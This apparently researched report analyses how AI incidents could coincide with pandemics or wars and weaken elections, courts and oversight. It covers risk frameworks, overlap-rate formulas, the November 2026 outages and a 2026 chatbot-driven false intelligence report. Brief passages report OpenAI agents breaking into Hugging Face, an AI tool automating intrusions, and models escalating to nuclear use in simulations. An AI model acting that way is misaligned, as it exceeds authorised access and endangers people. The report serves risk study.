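# AI incidents that coincide with pandemics or war, and what they could do to democratic institutions

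## What is a compound catastrophe?

A compound catastrophe is an overlap of two or more severe shocks whose combined harm differs from the sum of the harms each would have done alone. An earthquake during an epidemic is a familiar example. This report covers serious AI incidents that coincide with a pandemic, a conventional war or both, and the damage this could do to elections, legislatures, courts and the public's ability to hold rulers to account.

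In a hypothetical example, a country has been at war with its neighbour for eight months. The army has called up a third of the electoral commission's staff, so the commission now relies on an AI system to keep the voter register current as displaced families move. Three weeks before a parliamentary election, a faulty update causes the system to remove 400,000 living voters from the register, most of them from districts near the front. In peacetime, clerks would have caught the error and corrected it by hand, and the courts would have had time to hear complaints, but the clerks are now in the army and the roads are closed. Neither the war nor the software error alone would have stopped the election, but together they lead the government to propose postponing it until the war ends.

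Risk researchers analyze such an event in terms of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, define hazards as the events and processes that are the most immediate potential causes of a bad outcome. The war and the faulty update are both hazards in the example. Vulnerability is the property of a system that determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard produces. In the example, the commission is vulnerable because it has no spare clerks. Exposure is where hazard and vulnerability meet, in this case the voters whose records passed through the AI system. For an earthquake, exposure depends mostly on where people live. On a global scale, it is harder to separate from vulnerability, since air travel can turn a local outbreak into worldwide exposure, and Arnscheidt and colleagues count such exposure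 as part of vulnerability.

The distinction matters because it is hard to judge harm from a list of hazards alone. In a country at peace, the same update would have caused the commission only brief embarrassment.

### Four kinds of overlap

In a coincidence, the shocks have no causal link, but their harms can still compound. Desert locusts began to swarm in 2019, before the Covid-19 pandemic, and ravaged crops across East Africa as the virus spread. The pandemic made the harm worse because it delayed the pesticides and equipment that crews needed to fight the swarms.

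In a cascade, one shock triggers or worsens the next. For example, on 11 March 2011 an earthquake off the coast of Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant. The flooding disrupted the plant's emergency generators and cooling systems, and three reactors melted down over three days.

A common cause makes several things fail together without any of them causing another to fail. *Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes how two decades of easy credit helped inflate bubbles in housing and natural resources, both large by the late 2000s. Similarly, if hospitals, banks and tax offices all licensed an AI model with a hidden defect, that defect could make them fail together.

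Shared vulnerability means that unrelated shocks do their damage through the same weak point. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe a food supply that increasingly depends on a few staple grains, a few companies and a few countries. A crop disease and a naval blockade are very different hazards, but either could cause hunger because of this dependence.

Real events mix these kinds. In the invented election, the timing of the update was a coincidence, but the war caused the shortage of clerks. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Engineers can break a cascade at one of its links, and a regulator can remove a common cause. There is little to do about pure coincidence except keep resources in reserve.

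### The shocks and the institutions

An AI incident here means an event in which the failure, misuse or unauthorised action of an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it. A drone that picks a target nobody authorised counts as an AI incident, even during a battle, but one that hits the target its operator chose does not. Near misses are included because they can set off the same alarm and emergency measures as a disaster.

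A pandemic is an epidemic of infectious disease that has spread across countries and continents. An outbreak confined to one country is not a pandemic, though it may strain that country's government just as badly. A conventional war is armed conflict between organised forces without nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The term includes civil wars but not peacetime cyberattacks. If one side releases a pathogen, the war is no longer conventional, but a resulting pandemic is still included in the definition above.

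The institutions at risk are elections, legislatures, courts, and the means by which citizens find out what their government is doing and object to it, such as a free press, public audits, and the right to assemble. A crisis can damage these in two different ways.

A compound catastrophe can reduce governance capacity, meaning the staff, money, information, authority and attention with which a government can act. It can also weaken democratic constraint, meaning the ability of voters, judges and legislators to hold that government to account. Either can happen without the other. If half of a health ministry's staff are ill and its computers are down, the state can hardly act, but it remains accountable while the courts still sit and the opposition still questions it. If a government suspends parliament, postpones the election indefinitely and runs an excellent vaccination campaign by decree,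 it has weakened democratic constraint while doing well by most measures of crisis management.

A loss of capacity can become a loss of constraint without anybody planning it, because an election needs clerks, polling stations and an accurate register. Constraint can also be lost through politics. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) draws on older work in security studies to explain that a problem often becomes a "crisis" when someone persuades the relevant audience that it threatens the nation's existence and calls for measures outside normal politics. Two simultaneous shocks give that person more material for the argument.

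### Double catastrophe

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013), a climate research paper, gives an early and unusually exact statement of the idea. It considers what would happen if humanity cooled the planet artificially and then lost the means to continue. The technique, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), puts fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The particles fall out within about five years, so people have to keep replacing them. In computer simulations, if the injections stop, the suppressed warming returns at around 2 °C per decade, ten times the actual rate when the paper appeared.

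That prospect gives everyone a strong reason never to stop the programme. Baum and colleagues therefore asked how large a shock, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, would have to be to force it to stop. The answer depends on who runs the programme. A local epidemic or economic collapse might be enough to stop one rogue state, but the shock must be enormous if a broad coalition is in charge and many members could carry on alone. Baum and colleagues reckon that neither the First World War together with the 1918 influenza nor the Second World War would have sufficed, because both left major industrial countries with their technical capacity intact. A collapse that was large enough would leave scattered farming communities, which might manage to feed themselves by hand in a stable climate but might not know which crop to plant in one changing this fast.

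Baum and colleagues then set out the decision in terms of expected value (EV), where each term is already weighted by its probability:

EV(SAI) = [EV(S) + EV(A) + EV(D)] − [EV(R) + EV(C)]

The first bracket covers the scenarios with a geoengineering programme. The programme succeeds (S), stops while society is otherwise intact (A), or stops because society has collapsed (D, the double catastrophe). The second bracket covers the scenarios without a programme, which are regular climate change (R) and the same collapse without a programme to interrupt (C). An analyst who studies climate risk in isolation leaves out D and C, which might decide the question, and compares little more than S with R. This makes geoengineering look better than it should.

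The argument depends on D being worse than C. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this is open to doubt, since a society spared decades of warming might be in better condition when the collapse came. Overlap doesn't always make things worse either, since ash from burning cities after a nuclear war would offset part of the returning heat, at least for a while. Their scenario describes only what could plausibly happen, and they built it with what they call "virtually zero understanding" of how survivors would cope.

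Still, a protection that needs constant upkeep becomes dangerous when the people who maintain it are gone. A state takes on the same kind of risk when it hands vital work to AI systems that stay safe only through the attention of a small skilled staff, because a pandemic could leave nobody to oversee them.

### Synchronous failure and risk factors

Baum and colleagues followed one chain of events. Two years later, Homer-Dixon and colleagues asked why crises seem to arrive together. They name three long trends: human economic activity has grown very large relative to natural systems, the connections between human systems have become denser and faster, and institutions and technologies have become more alike. These trends feed three processes. In a "long fuse big bang", stress builds slowly until a system changes suddenly. In "simultaneous stresses", several stresses affect one system at the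 same time. In a "ramifying cascade", a sudden failure spreads through a tightly connected network.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues' main example is the 2008 financial crisis. Oil rose from $90 to nearly $150 a barrel between January and June, and American petrol passed $4 a gallon in early June. In the outer suburbs of California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida, many residents had thin finances and commutes of two hours or more, and houses there made financial sense only while fuel was cheap. Mortgage defaults soared, the securities built on those mortgages lost their value, and by late September the investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed. Homer-Dixon and colleagues concede that researchers disagree about what set off the crash, so their explanation is a proposal. It still shows how specific a claim of causal linkage has to be, because it identifies who could no longer pay for what, and in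 which month.

The most useful part of their framework for governments is the idea of overload. A system fails when the stress on it exceeds its capacity to cope. They distinguish stresses that multiply, where each is necessary (a mosquito-borne disease needs both the pathogen and the mosquito), from stresses that add, where either could be enough alone. This distinction is slightly too simple, because stresses can also add up to an overload when neither would be enough alone. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a government can cope with ten units of stress, a war brings six and an AI incident brings five. The government could cope with either one, but not both. So crises can cause a compound catastrophe without interacting, if their combined stress exceeds the government's capacity.

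Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that crises have often spurred invention and left societies better off. But they argue that past crises usually left some regions unaffected, which could supply money, goods and knowledge for the repair, and that a tightly connected world has fewer such regions. Their argument is about global shocks, so it has less force for a single country whose neighbours are in good order.

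In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "risk factor" for a condition that raises the chance of catastrophe without being the catastrophe itself. Great-power war is the standard example. War is a shock that a government must survive, and it may also make AI incidents more likely, for instance by pushing armies to deploy systems before testing them properly.

### Does "polycrisis" explain anything?

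The sociologist Edgar Morin and his co-author Anne Brigitte Kern coined "polycrisis" in the 1990s. Jean-Claude Juncker, then President of the European Commission, applied it to Europe's troubles over migration, finance and Brexit. The word became fashionable at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2023 and met an immediate backlash. Homer-Dixon reports in *Why so much is going wrong at the same time* that critics in the political centre and on the right call it a fancy buzzword. Others object that crises have always intersected, or that the word hides the capitalist interests behind the world's problems. The harshest criticism is that it describes only a feeling that everything is going wrong at once, and explains nothing.

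Lawrence and colleagues agree with critics that the term "polycrisis" is of little use for a mere coincidence of crises, and they describe it, as commonly used, as "a buzzword with little substantive content". Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood similarly complain in *Earth’s polycrisis is no mere illusion* that most people who say "polycrisis" mean "perfect storm".

A stricter definition limits the term "global polycrisis" to cases where crises in several of the world's systems feed one another and leave humanity with a markedly worse future. Under this definition, a crisis must do actual and sudden harm to large numbers of people, so the Cuban Missile Crisis doesn't count, because it created only an acute risk of such harm. Crises begin when a fast trigger meets slow-moving stresses and pushes a system out of its usual equilibrium. They can then connect in three ways. Common stresses weaken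 several systems together, domino effects carry a failure from one system to the next, and inter-systemic feedbacks send the effects back to where they started. In one example that bears directly on democracy, economic turmoil, nationalist authoritarianism and declining international cooperation may each strengthen the others until the world tips into mass violence.

By this definition, the word is useful only where somebody can say which crisis worsens which, and how. A historian could check the claim that mobilisation removed the clerks who would have caught an error in the register, but "war, disease and AI all at once" describes no causal link to check. Lawrence and colleagues also leave their threshold of harm deliberately vague and observe that two entangled systems can be analysed well without the concept. For an AI incident in wartime, plainer terms such as "cascade" and "common cause"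 are usually enough.

### Risk from inside the system

Arnscheidt and colleagues connect this work to the study of global catastrophic risk, which they loosely define as the risk of events that kill a tenth of humanity or more. They argue that lists of catastrophic risks, in which they include Ord's book, tend to treat the hazard as if it were the whole risk. Asteroids come from outside the global system, but nuclear weapons, climate change, many biological threats and advanced AI arise within it. Governments and companies create these hazards through choices that are, or seem, reasonable from their own positions.

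Connections between systems can make a hazard worse. When the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the blockage cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Arnscheidt and colleagues call this amplification, and they borrow a thought experiment to explain how connection can both reduce and increase risk. If a hundred ladders leaning against a wall are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once. They also describe latent risk, which lies dormant until conditions change, and give interrupted geoengineering as an example. They think AI could contribute to catastrophe well before it matches human abilities across the board, by destabilising economies and societies in the way Atoosa Kasirzadeh's work on accumulative risk describes.

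They acknowledge two limits of the approach. Talk of "the system" can hide the people who make decisions, and a framework that starts from hazards with probabilities struggles when the hazards trigger one another. The first limit is serious for democracy because when an election is postponed during a pandemic, a cabinet or parliament made that decision and could have decided otherwise. The second affects any estimate of how often these shocks will coincide. If rivalry between states drives both the race to build AI and the danger of war, multiplying the separate probabilities won't give the probability of an overlap.

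## How likely is an AI incident to overlap with a pandemic or a war?

Multiplying the separate probabilities is still the place to start, because it shows how often the shocks would overlap by chance if they were independent. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether overlaps in the historical record are more frequent than independence would imply.

### Overlap by chance

Suppose pandemics begin at a rate of *a* per year and last *d* years, while major wars begin at a rate of *b* per year and last *e* years. Both are rare, and neither affects the other. A pandemic is then under way for a fraction of about *ad* of the time, so a new war has roughly that chance of breaking out during one. Since wars begin at a rate of *b*, wars break out during pandemics at a rate of *b* × *ad* per year. A pandemic can also begin during a war, at a rate of *a* × *be*. Adding these gives the rate at which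 a pandemic and a war begin to overlap:

*ab*(*d* + *e*)

Now add AI incidents, which begin at a rate of *c* per year and last *f* years. All three shocks overlap from the moment the last one begins, provided the other two are still going on. If the AI incident comes last, the rate is *c* × *ad* × *be*. If the war comes last, it is *b* × *ad* × *cf*, and if the pandemic comes last, it is *a* × *be* × *cf*. The sum is:

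*abc*(*de* + *df* + *ef*)

Suppose, using invented rates, that pandemics begin at 0.02 a year (once in fifty years), major wars at 0.03 a year, and AI incidents at 0.1 a year. Pandemics and wars each last three years, and AI incidents last three months (0.25 years). Overlaps between an AI incident and a pandemic then begin at a rate of 0.02 × 0.1 × 3.25 = 0.0065 a year, and overlaps between an AI incident and a war at 0.03 × 0.1 × 3.25 = 0.00975 a year. The total is about 1.6% a year, or once in roughly sixty years. Overlaps of all three begin at 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.1 × 10.5 = 0.00063 a year, about 0.06%, or once in roughly 1,600 years.

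The 1.6% is low mainly because AI incidents are rare in the example. Once an AI incident happens, it has about a 16% chance of overlapping with a pandemic or a war, because those shocks last so long. The 16% is more relevant to a government planning its response to an AI incident.

If AI incidents are three times as frequent during a pandemic or a war, the annual chance of all three overlapping rises from 0.06% to about 0.19%, and the annual chance of an AI incident overlapping with one of the other two rises from 1.6% to about 4.6%. Both figures roughly triple because AI incidents are short. When one overlaps with a longer crisis, it has nearly always begun during that crisis, when the higher rate applies.

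The formulas work only if each shock is under way for a small share of the time. If "war" means any armed conflict anywhere, one is always under way, so every AI incident overlaps with a war. That overlap is uninteresting because most of those wars put no strain on the country whose election or parliament is in question.

### Where the rates could come from

Pandemics have the longest record. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) measured the intensity of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, defined as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had changed how outbreaks ended. The distribution of intensity has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of an epidemic falls slowly as its intensity rises. Combining this distribution with the number of epidemics between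 2000 and 2019, they estimate that an epidemic as intense as Covid-19 should recur every 59 years on average. That is a probability of about 0.017 a year, close to the 0.02 in the example.

But lockdowns and quarantine reduced the Covid-19 death toll. If the virus would otherwise have killed eight times as many people, the high end of the modelling Marani and colleagues cite, an epidemic of that intensity should recur every 209 years. One like the 1918 influenza should recur every 400 years. So the pandemic rate varies almost sevenfold depending on how deadly an epidemic must be to count as a pandemic, and the estimate for the triple overlap varies with it.

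The rate also changes over time, which a formula with a single fixed *a* doesn't account for. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, and the yearly chance of one on the scale of 1918 ranged from 0.27% to 1.9%. Marani and colleagues think that chance could triple in the coming decades if diseases keep emerging from animals at an increasing rate.

The recent figures for major wars are forecasts. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites forecasters who put the chance of a global war at 20% to 45%, and the chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan at 36% to 71%. If the odds of global war cover the twenty years to 2043, they equal a constant 1.1% to 2.9% a year. The example's 3% is therefore at the high end for a global war, though it may be low for a broader class of major wars. The paper acknowledges that its authors are not experts in war and that such forecasts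 are hard to base on quantitative analysis. It also predicts that AI progress will raise the odds of war, in which case *b* and *c* are not independent.

There is no agreed rate for AI incidents, partly because there is no agreed definition. A count that includes every near miss might find several in a year, while a count limited to mass-casualty events might find none. If AI incidents happen once a year instead of once in ten years, the 1.6% becomes 16%. The record is also short, and the technology changes so quickly that incidents from a few years ago are a poor guide to the next few years. Some researchers decline to estimate at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), for example, traces ways AI could contribute to catastrophe but gives no numerical probability of extinction.

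This gap is also a commercial problem for insurers. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) applies actuarial methods to AI services sold by subscription. The standard actuarial tool for shocks that arrive together is a copula, a function that lets actuaries adjust how often large losses coincide without changing the probability of each loss. To set it, they need a value for "tail dependence", the tendency of extreme losses to happen together, but there are too few AI catastrophes on record to calculate one. The paper suggests borrowing the value from similar events, such as cloud outages and faulty releases of AI models.

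### When the shocks are not independent

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a probability estimate is suspect if the chance of a flaw in the argument behind it is much larger than the estimate itself. This concern applies to the 0.06% estimate for a triple overlap, which assumes that the three shocks are independent. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure of that assumption and thinks that, if it is wrong, the true rate is ten times higher. Weighting the two possibilities gives about 0.17% a year, and more than two thirds of that comes from the possibility that the shocks are dependent. The factor of ten is a guess, but anyone who uses 0.06% is also guessing that dependence would not change the rate.

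There is some evidence that shocks in general cluster. *Dynamics of the polycrisis* (Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues, 2025) mapped national shocks in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. A later summary of that work in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Delannoy, Nyström and Rocha, 2025) reports that different types of shock increasingly struck the same country in the same year, especially between 1970 and 2000. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Shocks and polycrises* (2025) describes the clustering as statistically significant.

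A rise in overlaps is weaker evidence of dependence than it looks, because overlaps rise faster than the shocks themselves. By the first formula, if two independent shocks both become twice as frequent, they overlap four times as often. Delannoy, Nyström and Rocha also warn that records miss many events and that researchers understand little about how shocks cause one another. They found that co-occurrence levelled off or declined in every region after 2000. This is some evidence against Homer-Dixon and colleagues' argument that denser connections make crises arrive together, since the world did not become less connected over that period. But the data stop just before Covid-19 and cover shocks within countries, while Homer-Dixon and colleagues wrote about the whole world.

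Shocks with a common cause can overlap more often than independent shocks would. Suppose wars never cause AI incidents, but rivalry between states makes both more likely. Half of all decades are tense, with both rates at 1.5 times their long-run averages, and half are calm, with both at 0.5 times. The rate of overlap is proportional to the product of the two rates, so it is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the formula's value in tense decades and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 times in calm ones. These average to 1.25, so wars and AI incidents overlap 25% more often than the formula predicts.

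A cascade, in which the war itself causes the extra AI incidents, could produce the same 25% excess in the record. The difference matters to a government that wants fewer AI incidents, because a ceasefire would help if the fighting were causing them. If rivalry caused both the war and the incidents, the incidents would continue after a ceasefire for as long as the rivalry did. Timing is one way to distinguish the two explanations, since AI incidents should become more frequent after war breaks out in a cascade but should already be frequent in the tense years beforehand if there is a common cause.

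### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, a run of technical failures in the United States raised this problem. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* recommends using events of this kind as a stand-in for AI catastrophes. The dates below come from Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026), and most of the explanations come from the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*.

| Date | What failed | First explanation |
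|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365, including Outlook and Teams | A latent defect that overwhelmed servers under certain loads |
| 13 November | Air traffic control across the country | A data overload and a newly installed router |
| 16 November | Transactions at JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug |
| 16 November | Aircraft data at United Airlines | An unspecified technology failure |
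| 17 November | The classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled routine maintenance |
| 17 November | Apple's iCloud and App Store | An unspecified internal update |
| 17 November | The National Weather Service's website | Routine network maintenance |

The worst was the halt to air travel on 13 November, the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 2001. Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, according to Protos.

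Many people doubted that this was chance. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable" and suggested that the systems shared something, such as a vendor, an update or AI. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind all the failures but could not rule it out.

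Judging Marlin's claim requires a base rate, and the result depends heavily on which one is chosen. If failures big enough to make such a list happen at random thirty times a year, six or more would fall in the same week about once in 600 years. At a hundred failures a year, that would happen about twice every three years. Nobody had decided in advance how big a failure had to be to count, and once the public was alarmed, reporters had reason to include smaller ones. For example, the National Weather Service's website was down for about an hour, which would hardly have made national news a month earlier.

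Rob Karas's team at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, compared the week's outages with those of the previous 52 weeks. Karas said on 18 November that outages were "up a little bit", but not by enough to make a big difference (MeriTalk, 2026). This is good evidence against a general breakdown of the internet, but weaker evidence about big failures, because a handful of them would barely change a total made up mostly of small ones. The largest outages can cluster even when small ones are independent, which is the pattern that tail dependence measures.

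The government's explanations did not quite agree. On 17 November the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called the failures "completely unrelated" and said they had different causes. The same day Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, pointed to institutions that were upgrading and patching vulnerable systems, according to WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*. The next day Clayton told a House committee that these were "separate service outages" due to maintenance and technical changes, according to The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026). When a congressman asked whether it was all coincidence, Clayton said there was no indication the events were related, according to Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures*.

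Clayton's account rules out an attacker and a cascade from one organisation to the next. Unlike Rubio's, it allows for a common cause, because separate organisations can break their own systems for the same reason.

The leading suspected common cause of the outages was a rush to fix flaws that AI tools had found. In October, AI helped to uncover two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. On 21 October the FBI, the NSA and CISA told organisations to patch their systems immediately or take them offline. According to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*, several sources traced the NSA's outage to this patching, and Clayton did the same on television. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that because AI can find vulnerabilities across huge numbers of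 systems at once, everyone has to patch at once, which older systems can't handle. According to the Financial Times, as cited in Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, also suspected that multiple patches had brought down the NSA network.

The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) cites a report in the trade publication Nextgov/FCW, in which two unnamed people said that most of the outages appeared to be linked to rapid patching. It also cites a report in The Record that it was unknown whether AI or people had found the PHP flaw.

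Hurried patching explains the NSA outage well, but it doesn't explain the ground stop. Bryan Bedford, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave preliminary findings on the ground stop at a hearing on 1 December. A contractor's technician had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He came back on 13 November and forced the installation through, unaware that the fibre-optic line had a fault. The router then flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* reports that controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centres for high-altitude traffic had intermittent radar and communications. The failure began with a hardware upgrade and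 cascaded within a single network. The technician's first attempt was on the same day as the PHP warning, which shows how easily coincidences occur.

Microsoft's outage fits the theory poorly too. PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* calls the incidents unrelated and reports that Microsoft introduced the bug in July, months before the PHP warning. The bug appeared only under certain loads, though, so something new could still have triggered it in November. The banks' failures are harder to judge. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes them, like the NSA's, to a rapid succession of patches for flaws that AI had discovered, but it doubts that one cause explains the whole week. JPMorgan Chase blamed only an internal bug, and CBS News reported that it was not yet clear whether the bank, airline and technology outages had the same cause.

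So hurried patching probably caused one of the seven failures and may have contributed to a few others. A broader explanation, that old systems are failing because organisations now change them too fast, would also cover the FAA's router, but it fits almost any outage in any year and so can't explain why these fell in one week. A proper test would check whether outages were more common among organisations that had just patched PHP than among similar ones that hadn't. That would require patching records from many organisations, and Marcus Rogers of Purdue University complained to the Los Angeles Times that companies and agencies were releasing little information.

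Even if patching had caused every failure, the week would be a poor example of an AI incident, because the AI tools worked as their users intended. They found real flaws, and people broke things in the hurry to fix them. The week is better evidence of how AI could make failures happen together. When a tool finds the same flaw in thousands of systems on the same day, thousands of administrators have to hurry to fix it at the same time.

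### A year of overlapping shocks

The outages also came during, or just after, a war. American and Israeli forces began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and on 9 November President Trump declared the war "militarily, effectively over", according to *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'* (Goel, 2026). The next day, The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?* reported intermittent strikes by both sides and almost daily attacks on tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. If the war ended when Trump said it did, the outages came a few days after it. The overlap rate depends directly on how long wars last, but real wars seldom have the clear end dates that the formulas require.

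There were also AI incidents during the war. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. From August, criminals and other hackers used ARTEX, an open-source AI system that automates cyber intrusions, against organisations around the world, according to an FBI warning quoted by the Los Angeles Times. The Democratic Republic of Congo also had an Ebola epidemic in 2026, but the overlap of these events in one year doesn't show that such shocks now tend to come together.

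However, an Ebola epidemic in one country is not a pandemic, and epidemics in Congo are common. *Global, regional, and national impact of epidemic disasters on health workforce equality* counts 1,185 epidemic events worldwide between 1990 and 2019. Congo had 72 of them, or 2.4 a year, more than any other country. If that rate held steady, Congo would have about a nine in ten chance of at least one epidemic of some kind in any year, with or without a war in the Gulf. Ebola epidemics are rarer, but someone looking for an overlap in 2026 would probably have accepted cholera or measles too.

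The more dependence between the shocks raises the probability of an overlap, the stronger the evidence an overlap provides for dependence. In the worked example, an overlap of all three shocks is three times as likely if crises triple the rate of AI incidents as if they have no effect, so seeing one would be modest evidence of dependence. But if a regional epidemic counts as a pandemic and a near miss counts as an AI incident, an overlap in a war year is likely whether or not the shocks are dependent, and seeing one is hardly evidence of dependence. The evidence is even weaker if people choose which year to study after noticing the overlap.

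More years of data would help, but only slowly. At the example's rates, about 16% of AI incidents would overlap with a pandemic or a war if the shocks were independent, and about a third would if crises tripled the rate of AI incidents. An analyst would need thirty or more AI incidents to distinguish these two cases with reasonable confidence, which would take over two centuries. More frequent incidents would shorten that time, but the technology would still change many times before there were enough. For now, tracing particular links provides better evidence, as when investigators connected the NSA's outage to a patch.

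## How could one of these shocks cause or worsen another?

To link two shocks, an investigator has to show what the first one changed and how that change caused or worsened the second. More often, the first shock worsens one already under way, which takes different evidence to prove. Fighting in eastern Congo, for example, may be responsible for many of the Ebola infections there in 2026, even though it did not create the virus.

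### From war to AI failure

In wartime, officers have less time to decide, and a late decision can lead to deaths, so they have a reason to act on information before anyone has checked it. If the information came from an AI system, an error that a slower process would have caught can reach armed troops.

Something close to this happened in the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report that circulated across the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces were preparing to board the ship when officials discovered the error.

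The error began with information from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and reached the wrong conclusion about the material on board. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the analyst did not notice the mistake and then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.

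The second use may have done as much damage as the first. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* points out that military officials trust documents in that format. If the analyst had pasted the chatbot's answer into an email, somebody would probably have asked where it came from. The standard format hid the answer's origin, and officials treated the report like any other.

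Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials read the report more closely and discovered that an AI chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship sailed on. To prevent a repeat, officials would need to know what prompted the closer reading, because a routine review would probably catch the next error but one officer's hunch might not.

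Nearly all of this comes from four people whom CNN did not name. Hindustan Times attributes the boarding party and the aircraft to only two of them, while Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes those details to all four. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the region, had no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Many outlets repeated CNN's account, but that does not make it more reliable.

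If the account is accurate, it is a clear case of an AI near miss during a war, but it is less clear that the war weakened the checking. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), Shen Yi, who studies cyberspace governance at Fudan University, says that AI's advantages create risks when speed comes before verification. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the story, but one of CNN's sources said much the same: "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster."

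Neither of them blamed the war for the hurry, though. According to Știrile ProTV, some older intelligence officials thought that AI had pressured analysts to produce and share intelligence faster. Several sources told the outlet that young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools without enough questioning, and one said that this was not an isolated error in the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon's "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy", which aims to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff, dates from January, before the war began. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that there is also no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. An analyst with the same tools and habits could have made the same mistake in peacetime. Urgency can also weaken checks without a war, as when hurried patching probably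 brought down the NSA's network in November 2026.

The war affected what could follow from the analyst's mistake more than it affected the mistake itself. The United States was fighting partly to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, so a report of a nuclear cargo in the region was believable and alarming, and American forces were close enough to act on it. In the terms used earlier, the war increased exposure to the error, whether or not it made the error more likely.

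A 1993 mistake that involved neither a chatbot nor a war helps to separate these causes. American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship and the two governments argued for weeks before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such ingredients. That dispute moved slowly enough for the governments to agree on an inspection, whereas in 2026 aircraft were in the air before anybody rechecked the report. The war, AI or both may explain the difference, but two cases are too few to tell.

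Secrecy makes it harder to collect more cases. The public learned of the Chinese ship months afterwards, and only because a few people talked to reporters. Other errors of this kind may still be classified, so a count of published wartime AI incidents is probably too low.

### From AI failure to war

The same near miss is also the best evidence for a link in the opposite direction, from an AI error to war. American forces had no other known reason to intercept this ship, so the chatbot's error brought them close to a confrontation with a second nuclear power while they were already at war with Iran. The Maritime Executive wrote that a boarding would almost certainly have led to a significant diplomatic incident, which is a more cautious claim than "almost started a war". The *Yinhe* dispute ended with China angry and the United States refusing to apologise. An armed boarding would have been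 far more dangerous than an inspection in port, but China could still have responded with only a protest.

Besides supplying false facts, an AI system could contribute to a war by giving bad advice. Researchers have studied this by having language models play the leaders of countries in simulated crises. In an influential early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested five off-the-shelf models. Over 14 simulated days, the models responded to one another by choosing from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the escalations followed no predictable pattern. Some of the escalations included the use of nuclear weapons.

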